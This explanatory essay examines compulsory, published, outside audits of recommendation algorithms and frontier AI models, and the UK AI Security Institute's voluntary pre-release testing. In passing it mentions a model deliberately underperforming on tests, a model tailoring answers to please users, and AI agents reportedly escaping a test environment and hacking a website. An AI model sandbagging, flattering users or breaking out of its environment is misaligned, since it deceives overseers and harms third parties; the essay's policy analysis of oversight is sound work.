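# Compulsory public audits of algorithms by outside experts, and the UK's experience of testing AI models before release

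## What an algorithm audit is and who can carry one out

An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an automated system against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. Companies audit their own systems, and some agree to let outsiders do so. The dispute is over whether the law should require companies to open their most influential algorithms to independent experts and let the public read the findings.

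The question arises for both recommendation algorithms and frontier models. Recommendation algorithms select and rank the posts, videos or products that a user sees on services such as YouTube and TikTok. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The EU has already made audits compulsory for recommendation algorithms, through its Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits every year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models before release since 2023, so far only by voluntary agreement with the developers.

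British politicians are now arguing about whether consent is enough. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Twelve days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four international guardrails, including that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he added that the experts might work inside the AI companies. But that day he still only asked the companies to be open and offered them AISI's help.

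### Feeds and frontier models

A recommendation algorithm usually works in stages. A large platform holds far too many items to assess each one every time somebody opens the app, so a fast, fairly crude first step gathers candidates, perhaps a few hundred posts from accounts the user follows or on subjects that similar users like. A second step predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in particular ways, such as liking it, replying to it or watching it to the end. The last step turns these predictions into a score and sorts the candidates by it.

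In a simple version, the score is a weighted sum. Suppose a company values a reply ten times as highly as a like, so that score = P(like) + 10 × P(reply), where P is the predicted probability. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.6, while a post with a 50% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.5. If quarrels draw replies, posts that contain them rank higher, even though nobody at the company set out to promote them.

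The predictions are based on past behaviour. *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes two basic methods. Collaborative filtering recommends what similar users liked, while content-based filtering recommends items similar to those the user liked before. Platforms can combine the two. Because each user has a different history, a feed has no single output for an auditor to examine.

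*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. A frontier model generates its answers one piece, or "token", at a time, drawing each from probabilities that it computes with billions of learned numbers, called weights. Developers add safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. An examiner of a frontier model therefore wants to know what the model can do, such as assist a cyberattack, and whether the safeguards work. An examiner of a feed is more interested in what the system has been showing people, and which people.

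### The parts of an audit

Every audit has an object, criteria, evidence, an examiner and a report, and audits can differ on each.

An audit can cover one ranking model, a finished product with its filters, or the whole company. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing the whole company, because a model can cause harm without reaching customers, for instance if someone steals it.

Criteria are the weak point of an algorithm audit. They can come from a statute, a technical standard or the company's own promises, but outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation there is often no agreed standard to apply. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 paper by the four UK regulators who coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but not assurance. The problem is acute for frontier models. The Commons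 committee put missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds at the top of its list of gaps. Without them, a British tester can report what a model did but has no statutory threshold for failing it.

Writers also disagree about how much evidence an examination needs to count as an audit. The DRCF uses "audit" for any assessment of an algorithmic system, from reading governance policies to inspecting data and models. *Making Audits Meaningful* (Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar, 2020) reserves the word for formal examinations with inside access, and excludes the automated collection of public pages ("scraping") that some researchers call independent auditing. Brundage and colleagues likewise define a frontier AI audit as requiring deep access to non-public information. The stricter definition has some merit, since a finding can be no better than its evidence, but it excludes much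 of what outsiders have done without a company's help. It seems more useful to count an academic study as an audit when it tests a system against a stated criterion and reports the result, and to assess the researchers' level of access separately.

### Who does the examining

A company's own staff have the best access to its algorithms, but their audits are the least credible. In early 2024, developers did most evaluations of proprietary AI systems themselves and chose which methods and results to disclose.

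In a commissioned audit, which some sources call second-party, the company chooses and pays an outside firm. It may do this voluntarily or because a law or regulator requires it, but a requirement alone does not guarantee a thorough audit. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to submit to outside audits of how it oversaw app developers' security practices. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues recount that the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, referred in its report only to Facebook's publicly available policies.

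Regulators can use legal powers to inspect systems themselves. Australia's competition regulator inspected the ranking algorithm of the hotel-search site Trivago and found that it favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those offering the cheapest rates.

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is now a research organisation within the Cabinet Office, and it describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI is not a regulator, and it depends on developers' cooperation for pre-release testing. In this kind of testing, which many sources call "pre-deployment" testing, outsiders examine a model before its launch.

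Academics, journalists and campaigners can also audit an algorithm without being hired or chosen by the company. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* set up 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos and tracked what the app recommended. Such work needs no permission, but the DRCF heard that those who do it can face legal sanctions for scraping. Independent research access, in which a company opens its data or systems to these researchers, would remove part of that difficulty.

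### Compulsory, public and by outsiders

People who call for "compulsory public audits by outside experts" want audits to be required, the results to be published, and the auditors to come from outside the company. Each of these can exist without the others. A tax audit is compulsory and the examiner comes from outside, but the result is private. A company that publishes its own safety tests makes the results public, but it does so voluntarily and without an outside examiner. A law could also require companies to assess their own systems and report the findings confidentially to a regulator.

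| Examination | Compulsory? | Public? | By outside experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU audits of large platforms under the DSA | Yes, every year | Yes, with redactions | Yes: a firm that the platform selects and pays |
| New York City's bias audits of hiring software | Yes, for employers that use it | A summary of results | Yes: an independent auditor, normally paid by the employer or the software's vendor |
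| AISI's pre-release tests | No | In part | Yes: government staff |
| Academic studies of feeds | No | Usually | Yes: researchers whom the company neither hires nor chooses |

The outside experts in the last column are in different positions. A firm has a paying client, a civil servant needs the developer's goodwill, and a university team may be studying a platform that might prefer to keep it out.

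### What the examiner can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies three levels of access from software testing to AI. With black-box access, the examiner sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about its internals. White-box access gives full access to the internals, including the code or weights.

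Black-box testing of a feed can show what the platform serves to a particular kind of account. For example, an examiner can register an account as a 13-year-old, linger on dieting videos and record what comes next. This does not show which part of the system is responsible, and a programmed account is only a stand-in for a real teenager. With a frontier model, the examiner can prove that a dangerous ability exists by getting the model to display it once. Proving that the ability does not exist is harder. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 tries, an examiner who makes the request 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the harmful answer (0.9999 to the power of 1,000), and the number of possible requests is practically unlimited.

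For a feed, grey-box access might mean the predicted reactions and weights behind each ranked post, or a step-by-step description of the algorithm in plain English. An examiner could then work out why one post outranked another, but would have to trust that the description matches the code that actually runs. For a model, a typical grey-box addition is the probability of each possible next token. The examiner can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a given answer to get the probability of that exact answer, and so can measure a one-in-10,000 response without waiting for it to appear. The most efficient automated searches for inputs that break a model rely on gradients, which are internal measurements of how each small change to an input would shift the output. Token probabilities do not supply these.

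White-box access helps less with feeds than one might expect. Reading the code and design documents can show what the system optimises for and which user data it draws on, but not what people end up seeing. As the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, programmers rarely write harmful behaviour into the code. It emerges when the system runs on real data, and in a large company individual engineers rarely understand how every part of the platform works. The Trivago inspection succeeded because the question was about the design, namely which factors the ranking favoured. Google argued more broadly in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right for feeds but much weaker for frontier models.

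Their example is an auditor who suspects that a model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Sample conversations can fail to reveal this even when it happens. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and check whether it can tell the two kinds of user apart. If it cannot, that is much stronger evidence than sample conversations can give that the model does not treat them differently. But nobody has fully explained how a large model computes its answers, so even auditors with white-box access cannot rule out hidden failures.

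Auditors cannot answer some questions by examining the system alone, such as where the training data came from or what the company's own tests revealed. For these they need documentation, datasets, deployment details and internal findings, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues concluded that this and white-box access allow far more scrutiny than black-box access alone, and that readers cannot interpret an audit properly unless the auditors state what they were able to see. To address the risk of leaks, the researchers proposed letting auditors run tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or bringing auditors into secure rooms on site, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

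*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because querying the actual system provides direct evidence of how it behaves. Deeper access would then supplement this testing.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time, which are often grouped together as "access". They say that examiners given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, since they cannot build new tests or rerun failed ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. Charnock and colleagues also count retraining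 a model on the examiner's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues had counted it as white-box, so an audit report that gives only the label leaves unclear what the examiner was able to do.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which emphasise what auditors must still take on trust more than what they can inspect. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

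## The case for compulsory audits with published results

The argument for making audits both compulsory and public has five steps:

1. The company knows far more than anybody else about its system.
2. Other people bear much of the harm when the system goes wrong.
3. A company that sets and marks its own test has reasons to pass it.
4. Candour costs a company customers if its competitors can stay quiet, so the duty should fall on all of them.
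5. Published results let other people check the findings and compare companies.

Someone might agree that companies shouldn't mark their own tests but still want audits to be voluntary, or want only a regulator to see the results.

### What the company knows, and who bears the harm

Most outside assessments of frontier models use public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers give assessors more access, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, the scope and whether the results are published. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders have no product to test. Brundage and colleagues expect private information to matter more over time. Developers already withhold some details of how their models might help someone build a weapon, since an attacker could use them,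 and a more capable model might deliberately do badly on a test.

With feeds, much of the hidden information is data about what the platform showed to whom. In *Regulating Platform Algorithms*, a brief written for the Open Technology Institute while the DSA was still a draft, Singh noted that Facebook and YouTube had begun in 2018 to publish information about their content moderation. Some platforms also gave limited accounts of how they ranked posts. But outsiders still knew little about how the companies developed and trained these systems, or how the systems affected users.

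A company does not fully know how its own system behaves. Brundage and colleagues treat developers' limited understanding of the risks as a reason for audits, separate from developers' incentives. People who work closely together can stop voicing doubts, and the company may lack an expert in the relevant kind of harm. So even an honest company could learn from an audit.

The claim about harm is a standard point in economics. Suppose a safeguard costs a company £10 million and prevents £50 million of expected harm, of which only £5 million would fall on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers. Society gains £40 million if the company installs the safeguard, but the company loses £5 million. Platforms face a version of this problem because, as Singh describes, they collect data on users to hold their attention longer and sell more advertising. They earn revenue from an extra hour of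 scrolling whether or not it was good for the user.

For AI, contracts can make the problem worse. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks.

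An audit alone does not change the sums in the example. The company still loses £5 million by installing the safeguard unless somebody acts on the finding, for instance if customers leave or a regulator orders the company to fix the problem. So it matters a great deal what a proposal says should happen after a bad result.

### Marking one's own test

A company can get a flattering result without lying. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one version of a safety test, and its developer tries ten versions. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The developer can then publish a pass and leave out the other results. Real test versions overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but the developer would face the same temptation. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether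 a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

Hiring an outside auditor does not solve this if the company still chooses the test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, and to be free to widen the audit when they find a problem.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, saying that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they selected. This is an overstatement, since AISI is neither a developer nor an assessor selected by one, but AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees.

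There is unusual agreement that commercial pressure makes this worse. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Karpf's reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, but it endorses that warning and calls the present race for customers and investors a recipe for the worst outcomes. Under this pressure, Brundage and colleagues write, managers can push safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time.

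### Why the duty should cover everyone

None of this yet shows that audits should be compulsory. A company could commission a thorough one voluntarily and advertise the result.

Careful companies spend money on being careful, while less cautious ones, according to Brundage and colleagues, "can make similar claims at lower expense". If two companies have equally flawed models and only one publishes an honest audit, some of its customers will move to the other. If both have to publish, those customers have no reason to move, so the duty removes the competitive disadvantage of being candid, at least among the companies it covers. Customers might still decide to use neither model, which gives companies a motive to hide things from the auditor. A law that requires audits therefore also has to say what companies must hand over.

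Wide coverage also lets auditors who see several companies pass on good practice from one to the next and notice problems that all of them share.

### Why publish

A confidential audit could correct the company's incentives if a capable regulator read it and acted on it. Publishing the results is a safeguard in case the regulator does not. It also opens the auditor to scrutiny, since other experts can ask why the auditor ran one test and not another.

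Compulsory published audits would also make algorithms easier to compare. Singh found that platforms published such different figures about their algorithms that nobody could compare them properly. A compulsory report in a standard format would solve much of that problem. Brundage and colleagues expect shared audits of frontier models to spare each business or government agency from having to investigate a model before buying it, which most lack the expertise to do.

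Companies can publish audit results without publishing their code. Sampson's petition to the UK Parliament, *Compel social media companies operating in the UK to make algorithms transparent*, asks for public explanations of how feeds work and secure access for regulators or researchers, but accepts that companies need not release source code or trade secrets to the public. The petition had 177 signatures in September 2026, far short of the 10,000 needed for a government response, so it is better evidence of what campaigners ask for than of public demand.

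Brundage and colleagues are themselves fairly cautious about publication. They would let auditors and companies publish summarised or redacted reports, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text. They also warn that a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Without a safeguard like this, a published pass could reassure people about a system that has since changed.

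### Which steps the opponents reject

Google argued in 2021 that testing a system's inputs and outputs is better than inspecting its source code. In doing so, it partly rejected the first step in the case for compulsory audits, because a company's private knowledge matters less if outsiders can learn enough by using the system.

The UK government has questioned whether regulation should target developers. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), the minister, answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that, for "the vast majority" of AI systems, regulation should apply where organisations use them. A hospital regulator would deal with AI in hospitals, and a financial regulator with AI in banks. The human rights committee's point about liability is a good reply, because the organisation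 using a system often cannot see the fault in it. The minister's phrase "the vast majority" also leaves room for an exception for frontier models.

Supporters of voluntary access mostly reject the claim that openness puts a company at a disadvantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, and he does not think the effect is sufficient, since the same essay asks for legislation.

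More generally, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 how disclosure can spread without a law. If buyers assume the worst about a silent company, the company with the best results will publish them. The next best then looks worse than it is unless it publishes too, and so on down to the worst. But this works only if buyers can trust what companies publish and know that the silent ones have something to disclose. Buyers cannot trust published results if they see only the one test in ten that succeeded, and somebody scrolling through a free video app is unlikely to know that the company behind it has anything to disclose.

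Some people accept most of the argument but would rather give access to researchers whom the company neither hires nor chooses, because they doubt that an auditor with a paying client is free of the conflict of interest. Others accept compulsory audits but reject full publication, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker before the developer has fixed them. This objection seems right for some details, and most proposals for frontier models allow for it.

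### Proposals for recommendation algorithms

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires audits of the largest platforms. Legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed weaker or narrower versions.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* in July 2025. Its inquiry followed the riots of summer 2024, when false claims about the killer of three girls in Southport spread quickly online. The committee concluded that the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content, did too little about misinformation, and that the platforms' business models rewarded its spread. It proposed, among other principles, that platforms' technology, including their algorithms, should be transparent, accessible and explainable to public authorities. It also wanted more research into how algorithms amplify harmful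 content.

The committee wanted the state to be able to inspect algorithms, which falls some way short of a yearly audit that anyone can read. The government's reply that autumn was even less supportive. Ministers agreed with many of the committee's conclusions but left it to Ofcom, the communications regulator, to decide whether to investigate how algorithms amplify harmful content.

The US Kids Online Safety Act comes closer to a public audit. Its Senate text would cover platforms that average more than 10 million monthly users in the United States and mainly host user-generated content and discussion. Each would have to publish a report at least once a year, based on an independent third-party audit, describing the foreseeable risks to minors and what it had done about them. The auditor would have to consider the platform's personalised recommendation systems and consult parents and young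 people, among others. The platform would have to give the auditor all relevant information and access to the relevant systems.

The clause directly addresses companies hiding things from auditors, but it is less clear about what counts as failure. The platform itself would issue a report based partly on the audit, and the bill sets no automatic penalty for a bad report. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's duties, and a damning public report would presumably help it build a case.

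The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. Audits appeal to American legislators partly for constitutional reasons. As Singh explains, the First Amendment prevents the US government from telling platforms which lawful content to keep or remove, so measures that require disclosure look easier to defend than rules about what a feed may show.

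### Proposals for frontier models

British MPs became more insistent in 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents got past limits their developers had set. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. On 22 September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed questions for the companies in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), including whether a company should be allowed to decide for itself that a model is powerful enough to need independent testing.

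Under voluntary testing, even a company that always cooperates with testers can avoid a test by judging that a new model does not need one.

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that testers see a model before release, that developers disclose incidents, or that anybody acts when public and company assessments differ. Several of the ten gaps it identified fit together as parts of one process. A statutory power of access would let examiners test the model. Developers would have to provide evidence before release that the model is safe enough, and somebody independent would check that evidence. A power to restrict or halt deployment would allow action on the findings. Any one of these measures would be much weaker alone. AISI, for example, is now in roughly the position of an examiner who has access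 but no one to act on the findings.

The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI, which makes practical sense. AISI's researchers learn a good deal from developers who talk to them freely, and developers would probably talk less freely to people who could fine them. The drawback is that the regulator would need its own technical staff or would depend on AISI's findings. The committee also says that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide how much risk is acceptable, rather than scientists.

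Besides audits, the committee's programme includes a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety. The general duty would partly address auditors' lack of criteria, but somebody would still have to specify how much prevention is enough.

The human rights committee considers a wider set of systems, including software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for discipline. According to its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block any that pose unacceptable risks. The committee wants a single statutory regulator, lighter rules for low-risk systems, and prior approval for those with a high risk of harming human rights. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee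 would also ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those that can evade human control.

Prior approval is a stronger form of compulsion than an audit, because a company that needs approval cannot launch until the regulator agrees, whereas an auditor only reports findings and leaves the decision to others. But the committee's demands for transparency mostly concern telling people when an organisation is using AI and what for. That would help someone who suspects that software rejected their job application, but it would not let outside experts check whether the software is fair.

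The government has not committed to any of this. It promised in the King's Speech of July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but Rijo noted in October 2026 that no AI bill had appeared. In a letter to the business committee's chair in September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

#### AVERI's assurance levels

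Brundage and several of his co-authors work at AVERI, an American institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. Their four levels of assurance run from AAL-1 to AAL-4, and only the first two are feasible so far. They recommend AAL-1, the level of today's best audits, as the starting point for all frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors get more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company.

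In a deep audit under this scheme, auditors could examine the model's internals, training records, computing use and governance documents, and interview staff. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and broader social harms such as addiction to AI. Private firms and non-profits would do the work, because Brundage and colleagues do not want to depend entirely on governments having enough expertise. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would follow the example of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors.

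Brundage and colleagues put more effort into incentives than compulsion, though people often cite their work in support of compulsory audits. Their main steps for spreading audits are to clarify insurance cover for AI risks and to write audit requirements into government contracts. A developer that went without both the insurance and the contracts could still refuse an audit. Brundage and colleagues also give a good argument for a legal duty when they say that wide participation matters, because otherwise careful companies pay for audits while the public remains exposed to the least careful ones.

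The levels also show the limits of what a law could achieve at present. Requiring AAL-1 would help by bringing companies that lag behind up to the best current practice, but auditors would still depend on the company's word. Requiring AAL-2 would be a real advance. Companies could not comply with a law that required AAL-3 now, because nobody knows how to achieve it.

#### Amodei's plan

In September 2026 Amodei called for evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to employees', and committed Anthropic to having them. In November he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. The legislation would let the government block risky training, and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much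 stronger model to help build the next one.

Evaluators embedded in a company all year could see things that a yearly audit would miss, such as a test the company ran and quietly dropped, or a model it uses only internally. They may, however, come to see things as their colleagues do. They would also probably need protection from being removed when they find something embarrassing, which is an argument for establishing their role in law rather than relying on the company's goodwill.

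Karpf objects to the proposal because of who made it. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and a leader has obvious reasons to like a rule that keeps every company in its current position. This is a reason to be suspicious of the speed limits, but it is a weaker argument against outside testing, which would also expose Anthropic's models to scrutiny, provided that Anthropic does not write the test.

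### The proposals compared

A dash means that the proposal's summary or outline does not settle the point.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What access | Who picks and pays the auditor | What is published | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science committee, 2025 | Social media platforms | Enough for public authorities to understand the algorithms | Public authorities would examine the systems themselves | — | — |
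| Kids Online Safety Act, Senate text | Platforms with over 10 million monthly US users | All relevant information and systems | In practice, the platform | A report at least once a year | No automatic penalty; the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the bill's duties |
| Business committee, 2026 | Frontier AI developers | Statutory access to models before release | Someone independent of the developer; payment — | — | Power to restrict or halt deployment |
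| Human rights committee, 2026 | Developers and users of AI, with the heaviest duties for high-risk systems | Enough for prior approval of high-risk systems | A statutory regulator would decide; payment — | When organisations use AI, and for what | Refusal of approval, or sanctions |
| AVERI, 2026 | Frontier AI developers | Deep access to private information, depending on the assurance level | Accredited private auditors; AVERI wants alternatives to payment by the company | A summary or redacted report | Mainly pressure from customers, insurers and government buyers |
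| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier AI developers | Employee-like access for embedded evaluators | — | — | Government power to block risky training |

The proposals with the clearest plans for publication have the weakest consequences. The Kids Online Safety Act and AVERI both call for something the public can read, but depend largely on other people to react to it. The two British committees that reported in 2026 and Amodei would let the state stop a company, but the public would learn less about what the examiner found.

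This may be partly because a regulator that can halt a launch has less need of public pressure. But the regulator would be basing a very expensive decision on evidence that outsiders could not check, in a field without agreed thresholds for failure. A developer that lost months of sales would want to see the reasons, and so would the people who had to trust the regulator when it allowed a launch. A short public statement of the tests, the access testers had and the conclusion would serve both, and could leave out anything that would help an attacker.

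## The case for voluntary access and against compulsion

British ministers defend voluntary testing mainly by its results. In July 2026 Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, complained to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, that AISI could not force companies to hand over their models, which left Britain relying on "the good graces of the Americans". Narayan replied that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had used a statute to get access to models before release. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that it had managed this "as a result of capability, not statute", meaning that the companies cooperate because AISI's staff are good at the work (Business and Trade Committee, transcript of *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*,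 2026).

Narayan did not rule out a law, but he argued that anyone who wants to replace a working arrangement has to show that the new one would get at least as much access. He called Britain's present access "very tenuous".

### Why a law might get less

A law compelling access could get testers into more companies but leave them knowing less about each one, because a developer might tell a technical body things that it would not tell a regulator. Suppose a developer's engineers suspect, three weeks before a launch, that a safeguard fails when users write in a rare language. If they tell AISI, its researchers can try to break the safeguard and help repair it. If they tell a regulator, they may be supplying evidence for a fine, so the company's lawyers will probably advise them to hand over only what the law requires.

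Aviation offers some support for this. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports for enforcement. But the regulator also inspects airlines under statutory powers, so confidential reporting can coexist with compulsory inspection if different bodies run them. The Commons business committee proposes a roughly similar arrangement, with a regulator separate from AISI. Much would depend on whether AISI had to pass on what developers told it.

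Ministers also argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. In February 2026 Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" might suit it poorly (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, said that medicines need approval before sale and AI does not. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet. A drug has a few intended uses that a regulator can test for, while a general-purpose model has countless uses, most of them unforeseen at launch. He preferred to have AISI assess models before release and regulators enforce existing law afterwards, with ministers closing specific gaps as they appeared. As an example, he cited the new powers the government had sought over chatbots that fell outside the Online Safety Act.

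This is a good argument against writing the tests into an Act of Parliament, but a weaker one against a law that gives testers a right of access and lets them choose and update the tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee credits voluntary cooperation with enabling AISI's work and agrees that regulation has to become more flexible, but still wants statutory powers.

Narayan also doubted that a power to stop releases would achieve much, since Britain cannot stop capable Chinese models that anyone can download. He wanted more effort put into making society resilient to the risks. His objection applies more to a power to block launches than to a power to inspect models. AISI can test a downloadable model without permission once it is out, but it needs the developer's help to see more of a closed model than an ordinary customer can.

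Maynard's best objection was that the access was worse than it sounded. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of one OpenAI model and had only interim results for two Anthropic models, after a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate them and offered the committee more detail. The public can't easily judge who is right, because the government treats the testing as confidential. When an MP asked in January which other developers had given AISI the kind of access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3, Narayan declined to give "a running commentary". Confidentiality probably helps AISI keep the companies' trust, but it leaves voters relying on the minister's word that the arrangement works.

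The arrangement also depends on the US government. In September the White House asked for the US to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tests them, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

### What the developers have asked for

Some developers want more compulsion than British ministers do. On 13 October 2026 representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gave evidence to the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. They appeared straight after former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). When it invited the companies, the committee had said it might ask whether pre-release testing should be legally mandatory and whether they would accept compulsory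 reporting of serious incidents. The companies' public positions differed considerably that autumn.

OpenAI had already asked the US Congress for a law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation "gates" before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also backs stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, under rules that tighten as capabilities grow. Anthropic's Amodei went further in his November plan, which would let the government block risky training.

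*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body, and in July proposed that the United States lead one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, it reports, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. An industry body could hire specialists and rewrite its tests faster than a legislature could. But FINRA is an odd model for a voluntary scheme because, although it is a private organisation, American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and a government agency supervises it.

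Meta joined the other three, Nvidia and xAI in a voluntary agreement with the White House at the end of September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. By early December the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

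This agreement is probably the best recent evidence for the voluntary approach. Six competitors went from a general promise to a deadline for hiring auditors in a little over two months, while the British government has yet to introduce the AI legislation it promised in 2024. But a company that misses a "morally binding" deadline breaks no law, and hiring an auditor does not settle what the auditor may see or publish. Two weeks before the agreement, a coalition of American campaign groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", so audits must be mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026).

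A company can support compulsory rules and still want them to be mild. OpenAI favours "harmonized" frameworks, which would spare it from complying with a different law in every state. The ARI letter warned Congress against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

Some opponents of regulating recommendation algorithms object to restrictions on personalised feeds rather than to audits. In *Comments to Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that favours innovation, Johnson and Kertai (2026) oppose broad restrictions because these would also remove the feeds' benefits. They would rather give users more control and support "appropriate transparency and independent research". Supporters of compulsory audits could accept nearly all of this, since a platform can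 keep running its feed while it is audited.

### Trade secrets

A platform's ranking formula is valuable to its rivals and to spammers, who could use it to push their posts up the feed. A frontier developer has more to lose, because its training methods may have cost billions of pounds to develop.

Protecting trade secrets is a strong reason not to publish a company's information, but a much weaker reason not to show it to an auditor in confidence. Companies already show their accountants and outside lawyers much that they would never publish, and a trade secret usually keeps its legal protection when its owner shares it under a duty of confidentiality.

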